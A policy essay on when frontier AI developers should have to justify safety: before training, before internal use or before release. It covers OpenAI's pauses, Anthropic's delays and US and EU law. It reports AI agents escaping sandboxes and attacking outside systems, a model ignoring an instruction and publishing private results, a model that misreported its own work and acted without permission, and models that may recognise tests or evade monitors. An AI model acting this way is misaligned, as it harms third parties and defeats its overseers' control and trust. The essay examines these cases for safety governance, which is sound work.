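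A safety case due only before release could not have prevented this, because the public never had access to these agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aircraft had crashed on a test flight and hit people who were not passengers. American rules normally keep experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas, and OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to provide similar separation.

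The attack also shows a problem with leaving the safety case until late. To argue that a model is too weak for a dangerous task, a developer has to test it at full strength, often with its safeguards removed. OpenAI was running this kind of test. So a test that produces evidence for a safety case may need its own safety case, covering the sandbox, the monitoring and the means of stopping the test.

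### Why attention moved from release to training

Well before the attack, developers had promised to take precautions during development as well as at release. The early company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* call for tests during training, and for a halt to development if safeguards are too weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. Models that reach "Critical" also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

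Until August 2026, however, OpenAI had not suggested that any of its models might be Critical. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly concerns models already deployed outside the company and covers internal use only in some cases.

Meanwhile, companies were using their models much more for their own research. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

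On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways its tests had missed. In one case, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

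On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks, which made the framework's rule about development matter in practice. Sam Altman also said in an interview quoted in thezvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI's explanations of the shift differ slightly. Mia Glaese, one of its research leaders, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like Hugging Face, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said the attack was only part of the reason, and that its standards were tightening as its models grew more capable. Both explanations are plausible, since the models' improved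 hacking ability allowed the attack to do damage.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it strengthened the sandboxes and extended its monitoring. It was also delaying its largest planned RL run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. That delay ended on 28 August.

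Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The new safeguards did not prevent the next escape. On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet through a fault in the network's settings. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which would limit the damage from an escape if somebody noticed it.

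### The proposal of safety cases for RL

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for RL that treat safety cases as "an aspirational north star", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines rest on three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training should stop the model from learning bad habits, above all reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Developers should clean the training tasks, penalize attempts to cheat, and track how often a model recognizes a test.
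- Containment should keep the model in its sandbox even if it tries to leave. The developer should use unfinished versions of the model to search for gaps, after a safety analysis of that search.
- Monitoring should catch misbehaviour as it happens and pause the run automatically. The software that grades the model's work should not see its written reasoning, because the model might then learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and tells the monitors nothing.

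The guidelines also require staff to write "pre-mortems" before a run, in which they assume the run has failed and explain why. This partly answers Nancy Leveson's complaint that people who write safety cases look for reasons to think a system is safe. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run, according to thezvi.

All three approvers work for OpenAI, so the guidelines describe something close to the weak duty. They cover only RL, not pretraining, internal deployment or release. OpenAI says such documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, which implies that it does not yet. In Mowshowitz's summary, the guidelines list many safeguards but set no limit on tolerable risk. Without a limit, a reviewer can check whether OpenAI has taken the precautions, but not whether they are enough.

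The day before the guidelines appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in thezvi, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

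A check before release stopped this model, but only after OpenAI had trained it. The company hoped to keep the underlying pretrained model and put it through further RL. This would take little work if RL caused the bad behaviour, but if pretraining contributed to it, later models built on the same base might have the same fault.

### Reviews at each stage, and a threshold

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers more than RL. It divides model development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. As a model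 gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on the controls around it.

Research in this scheme includes training, so a review before internal deployment comes after the model exists. OpenAI also wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a process, a firmer statement than the September aspiration. But its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so there is no guarantee that anyone outside management will examine a particular case.

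On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that will examine its models during training and internal use, as well as its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

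In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but complains that they will not have the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He describes assessors who have a right to publish their conclusions but no power to stop a training run. This resembles the arrangement that falls between the weak and strong duties, in which an outside body reads the safety case but cannot reject it.

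The principle that OpenAI proposed on 30 November ties the demonstration to capability thresholds instead of stages. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. More generally, if a model gives the correct words probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

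exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*)

OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. With similar forecasts, a developer could often tell before pretraining whether its next model would cross a threshold, which would help it make a safety case before training.

But perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Models learn much of that reasoning during reinforcement learning, so a model could become more dangerous after pretraining without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the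 company's internal code.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. This is narrower than showing that the model is acceptably safe, because people might see a model doing something harmful and be too slow to stop it. OpenAI does not specify a figure for the threshold or say who would enforce it.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

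Anthropic has delayed an earlier step. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to Asianet Newsable. Protecting the weights is a sensible reason to delay pretraining, because theft is the main danger that pretraining creates.

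When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also waits 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it gives people time to study the new model. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

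A waiting period gives a developer time to write a safety case but doesn't replace one. Anthropic's wait, as described, ends after 14 days regardless of what the developer has learned. A safety case would keep the model out of the research until the evidence was good enough. Two weeks also looks short compared with the four months Apollo has for its work at OpenAI.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a safety case, because they set out what the company thinks its models could do and what might prevent harm. Amodei wants legislation requiring every frontier developer to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally.

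Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates, and it alone decides when the work is good enough. The article accepts that some delay probably did happen, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone checks which jobs used the new model.

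Those are good reasons not to treat the delay as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to think it achieves nothing, because six weeks of security work could make theft harder even if outsiders can't observe it.

### Do the documents have any force?

Mowshowitz welcomes most of these steps but doubts they bind anyone. He writes in thezvi that OpenAI's September guidelines would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company fully implemented them, but he does not think even that would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines work through a list of risks, which gives little protection against a risk nobody thought to list. He would also let the board and technical staff veto a run, and count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

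He has a similar worry about risk reports. He finds those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google informative, partly because they contain embarrassing admissions. But he asks in thezvi who will audit the reports and decide whether they are good enough, and he doubts that any rule could stop an unwilling company from producing an empty one. He also accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy the law and another that it actually follows.

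The record since July suggests that companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI halted training in September after an escape, and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing it deceive people. Both times it was responding to evidence of danger, whereas requiring a safety case would also stop a model when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI came closer to that standard in August, when it held back its largest RL run until it had more evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's delay is similar, since the company says no incident prompted it.

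### Would early checks prevent the research?

Some developers share Dean Ball's fear that an early check would block the work that shows whether a model is safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers must test systems in the real world, in small steps, because laboratory experiments are not enough. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

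The model that posted its results on GitHub supports this view. OpenAI's tests had missed its faults, and the company discovered them only by letting employees use it. If OpenAI had needed complete evidence before internal use, it might never have found out what its tests lacked. But the case also shows that the research can affect outsiders before anyone understands the model.

Karnofsky (2024) makes a related argument about standards in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Premature standards could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while mature ones might take decades to develop. He proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early, find out where they fail and keep revising them. This is an objection to immediately demanding a case as rigorous as a nuclear plant's, but not to asking for a rough one before training and improving it as evidence comes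 in.

A check on the next model also leaves developers free to study the ones they have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In August, OpenAI held back its largest run but continued with smaller ones. But developers can't learn everything they need from smaller models, so at some point the case has to rely on containment and a wide margin of safety.

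Drug regulators deal with the same problem by asking for only a limited case before the first small trial. An AI developer could likewise justify letting 50 employees use a model under close monitoring without showing that it would be safe for a billion people.

### How several checks compare with one

An invented example shows how the timing of the safety case affects the risk. In it, a dangerous model will certainly cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. The catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening during RL, 35% during internal use and 60% after release. Reviewers would recognize the danger 30% of the time before RL, 60% before internal use and 90% before release, because the evidence improves.

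| When reviewers check the model | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Before RL only | 70% |
| Before internal use only | 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 43% |
| Before release only | 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 46% |
| Before all three | 0.7 × (5% + 0.4 × (35% + 0.1 × 60%)) ≈ 15% |

The check before internal use does slightly better than the check before release. It misses four times as many dangerous models, but 40% of the catastrophes happen before the release check. If only 10% happened before release, a check at release would be the best single choice, leaving a 19% chance of catastrophe. The growing use of models inside companies is therefore a reason to move the main check earlier.

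The result for all three checks assumes that each has an independent chance of finding the danger. A model that can tell when it is being tested might pass all three, so later reviewers should look for different kinds of evidence than earlier ones did.

A safety case before pretraining can be fairly short, since the model cannot yet act and the developer knows little about it. It should cover theft, the choice of training data, the forecast of the model's abilities and the results that would make the developer stop. The developer needs a much fuller case before the model first runs programs, whether in RL or in a test with its safeguards removed. The developer would then have to revise that case before employees use the model for real work, and again before release.

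## What does the law require before a dangerous model is built?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to make a safety case, and get an outside body to accept it, before training a model. American state laws require developers to publish plans and report what they find. The EU also expects a written justification, but only around the time of release. The table lists the rules from least to most demanding.

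| Rule | What the developer must do | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Model report due by release; summaries of risks from internal use normally due every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports of serious incidents | Mostly by release | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
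| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks | Notice to the Commission can fall due before training ends; most other duties begin with release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Justify in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable | By release, with a short extension in some cases | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |

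### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight.

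Under SB 53, a company decides what to promise in its framework, but California can fine it for breaking those promises. A prior safety case is therefore binding only on a developer that has promised to make one before pretraining. The developer can also change its mind, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small, since $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

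New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025, a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Dario Amodei describes all three states' measures as transparency legislation.

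By early September 2026, the California legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for supporting both bills. Neither would require a developer to justify a model, but a regulator that wanted to judge safety cases would need such assessors.

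CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026. It concludes that the most demanding American bills failed and that the modest ones that became law matched what the industry was already doing.

### Europe asks for reasons

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

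The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the model meets them. It then sends the EU's AI Office a model report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that justification.

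The report has the content of a safety case, with an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. But the company can release the model before the AI Office accepts the report, and in some circumstances can send the full version up to 15 working days late. The Commission can later order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The code is also optional. Meta refused to sign it, and a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

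The promise about continuing development applies before release, so a signatory that judges the risk unacceptable during training should stop developing the model. This resembles the weak duty, because the developer chooses the standard and decides whether it has met that standard.

### Models that never leave the company

The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the Act, at least if all the agents came from an unreleased research model.

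The text mostly supports him. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

This exclusion has some limits. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, so a company that eventually sells a model can't ignore what might go wrong in training. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the computing power before pretraining, so the notice may be due while the model is still in training.

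Recital 97, which guides how courts read the Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A lab whose model writes most of the code for its public chatbot might struggle to qualify. But a lab that trained a very capable model, kept it off the market and used it only for research would have a strong argument that these duties did not apply, so Europe's rules are weakest for the internal research that worries many people most.

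### The test California dropped

California once considered a much earlier check. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer would have had to reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that could kill many people. The developer would also have had to allow a margin for safety and consider how others might modify the model.

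This called for an inability argument, the kind a developer can best support before training. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Without it, a developer could train the model only with strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan, and only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Companies and researchers objected that nobody could rule out such possibilities for a general-purpose model, and legislators gradually removed the idea. The final bill still required security, a shutdown method and a safety plan before training. The prohibition moved to a later stage, barring developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything but training and testing, if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators also cut a proposed state division to oversee frontier models.

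Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a cost threshold but a weaker reason to exempt the largest models, since a rule can apply to them first and to other dangerous models later.

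Even the first draft did not impose the strong duty. The developer would have certified its own determination to the state under penalty of perjury, and could then have started training without waiting for approval. But no later bill that reached an American governor required developers to show as much at such an early stage.

### Who could stop a model in the United States?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public could be at risk if even one company abandoned its voluntary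 commitments.

Trump's administration has also stopped model releases without such an agreement. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that the administration is "regularly preventing" frontier releases based on criteria it has not specified.

OpenAI wants Congress to replace this with mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls for common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under the federal plan OpenAI published in June, the evaluator could not block deployment. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build most of what the plan needs to work.

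Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, included options for blocking a model. In October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the terms, which Politico had obtained. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control.

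An independent evaluator that found such a danger would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt its development or use.

This is nearly the reverse of a prior safety case, because the government would bear the burden of proof. "Imminent" is also hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained. Suppose a developer admitted a 1% chance that its next model would kill everyone, which is 80 million expected deaths. If the danger was still a year away, a judge might agree that it was serious but refuse to call it imminent.

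An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, but the bill only loosely matches that framework. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested letting an agency act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and did not require the harm to be imminent. It also listed automated AI research as a fourth danger. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that the bill would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

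Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls had made two Anthropic models unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. A court hearing would at least give a company a known standard and a chance to respond. But a bill could provide both without limiting the government to acting only when disaster is imminent.

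Anthropic promised to revise its leaked bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. They would pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, which would leave a developer of superintelligence with nobody to make a safety case to.

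### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed a much stricter law than Anthropic's October draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an early outline. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of when each principle would apply:

- Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
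- A government agency or a licensed private body would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models, and the regulator could extend the wait.
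- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a capability threshold without safety and security measures to match.

The first principle goes further than any American law because it requires a risk assessment when training starts. But a risk assessment is not a safety case. A developer that accurately estimated a 5% chance of its new model causing a catastrophe would meet the requirement without having to justify taking that risk.

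The power to block training comes closer to the strong duty. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. It is unclear what happens if the regulator does nothing. Amodei's outline, as reported, lets the government veto training but, unlike the strong duty, does not require approval before it starts. Inaction might therefore let a model through, as it could with drugs under the American law of 1938.

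Amodei's fifth principle resembles OpenAI's statement of the same day, and Deutscher (2026) presents them together in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Amodei wants the government to block developers whose safeguards fall behind. A law that combined OpenAI's burden of proof with Amodei's government veto would come close to the strong duty if it also made developers wait for a decision.

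Congress had passed none of these proposals when Amodei published his. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects Trump to veto any regulation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

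### Could anyone judge the cases honestly?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict whether a model will be dangerous. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Amodei took part of this objection seriously for years. In his June essay, he accepted that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and explained that Anthropic supported only transparency rules in 2025 because laws written too early might miss the real dangers. He now thinks those dangers are clear enough to test for. His view is most convincing for cyberattacks, because models have already broken into real systems, and least convincing for loss of control, because a model may recognize that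 it is being tested.

Anthropic's framework includes a more practical option, which would stop the agency from acting on its own judgement of the risk. The agency could step in only when a required report was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would limit the harm an ignorant or biased agency could do, but the evaluators could be ignorant or biased too, and Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

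Under a simple veto, the government must find a danger before it can block a model, so a regulator that cannot recognize danger will block very little. Under the strong duty, the same regulator should refuse any safety case it can't follow. Westover and Sheffield's objection is therefore stronger against a simple veto than against the strong duty, unless political pressure leads the regulator to accept cases it does not understand.

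That pressure is one form of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it regulates. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of Amodei's September essay also worried that tighter rules would give established companies more influence over industry standards. Lehane replies that the largest labs already write most of their own rules, so public standards would reduce the labs' power. He would also exempt start-ups and researchers who work far from the frontier.

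Evaluators could also be captured by the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators on how rigorously they reason, assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, making them wait before taking jobs in the industry, and paying them from a common fund. These measures would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient evaluator. But the October draft would let a company pay its auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, so an auditor could still be lenient to keep a client.

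Some of Anthropic's critics doubt its motives because of the gap between the framework and the bill. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" when it appeared, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was arguing that people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying, because the draft contained none of the sensible ideas in Amodei's essay. Amodei says that advocating for his five principles will be one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's support for a bill that included them would be better evidence of this than another essay.

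Reports are easier to game than a licence. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, gives the example of the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. But Anthropic describes that document as largely an evolution of practices it has followed for years, which would make having a separate framework less suspicious.

The company's June framework proposes a stricter test. An outsider who reads the public version of a risk report should judge the overall risk much as someone with all the developer's information would. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish any disagreement with its main claims, and the government could punish false statements. ARI would add minimum federal standards for the safety frameworks themselves, so that a developer could not comply by promising very little.

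These checks would probably catch a company that lied about its results, but they are less likely to catch one that avoided the tests most likely to embarrass it. A duty to justify safety deals with this problem better than a duty to report, because it makes missing evidence count against the developer.

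## Do competition and the cost of delay excuse building without a safety case?

A developer can agree that it owes the public a justification and still argue against waiting until it has one. If it waits, a less careful rival may build the same system first. Meanwhile, people will die of diseases that the system might have helped to cure.

### Would the world be safer without the careful developer?

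The argument from competition concerns total risk. Suppose several companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe depends on which one succeeds first. If a careful developer stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it takes part, it has a 25% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry only a 10% risk.

| What happens | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
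| The careful developer stays out | 20% |
| It takes part, and its rivals carry on as before | 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5% |
| It takes part, and its rivals copy its safeguards, which cuts their risk to 15% | 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 15% ≈ 13.8% |
| It takes part, and the race speeds up, which raises its rivals' risk to 25% | 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 25% ≈ 21.3% |

More generally, taking part lowers the total risk only if

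*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*′ < *r*

where *q* is the developer's chance of finishing first, *s* is the risk from its own system, and *r* and *r*′ are the risks from its rivals' systems without and with its participation. In the example, the developer does more harm than good once it pushes its rivals' risk above about 23.3%. If it had only a 10% chance of finishing first, the limit would be 21.1%, so a company that is unlikely to win can do harm by speeding up the race only slightly.

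Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company. Anthropic believes it makes its rivals more careful, and it calls this strategy a "race to the top". According to an essay in thezvi, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then usually become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

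A developer that relies on this argument needs evidence for all four quantities, so it still has to make a case. The case must show that the world is safer with the developer than without it, instead of showing that its system is acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive. This is a sensible precaution, because a company is a poor judge of whether its own presence makes the world safer.

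The comparison also doesn't justify the remaining risk. A 17.5% chance of catastrophe is better than 20%, but still far above what any safety regulator would tolerate.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Some people claim that one developer's choice makes no difference. If that were true, the developer's work would also bring no benefit to justify taking part despite the risk, because somebody else would supply the same medicines and software.

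The claim is more persuasive when the replacement would be worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work and could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Anyone who cares only about consequences will probably tell George to accept, while Williams thought this advice gave too little weight to George's own commitments. But even if George should take the job, he is not entitled to skip the laboratory's safety checks just because the other chemist would have.

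Courts have also been reluctant to accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone.

Any developer can claim to be the most careful. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. People who left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023 as another alternative. All of these founders may have sincerely expected to be more careful than existing developers, but they added three competitors to the race. They can't all be the most careful, so an outsider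 has no reason to accept the claim from any of them without evidence.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

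In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result nobody wants. Anthropic writes that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

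In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting it:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to impose similar rules on everyone soon.
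- It might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The first reason has little to do with competition, because a developer without rivals would find its tests just as ambiguous. If developers have a duty to justify safety, ambiguous results count against them. Anthropic treated its results that way and added the relevant safeguards as a precaution. The third reason explains why a single company cannot meet the standard, but it is also a reason to expect that somebody will steal the weights. It supports going ahead only when combined with the fear of a worse rival.

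Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until it can match them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the policy still included an appendix on competitors.

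Neither promise would have much effect in a close race between companies that have no strong safety cases. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes the industry in roughly this way, with no clear leader and leads of a few months at most.

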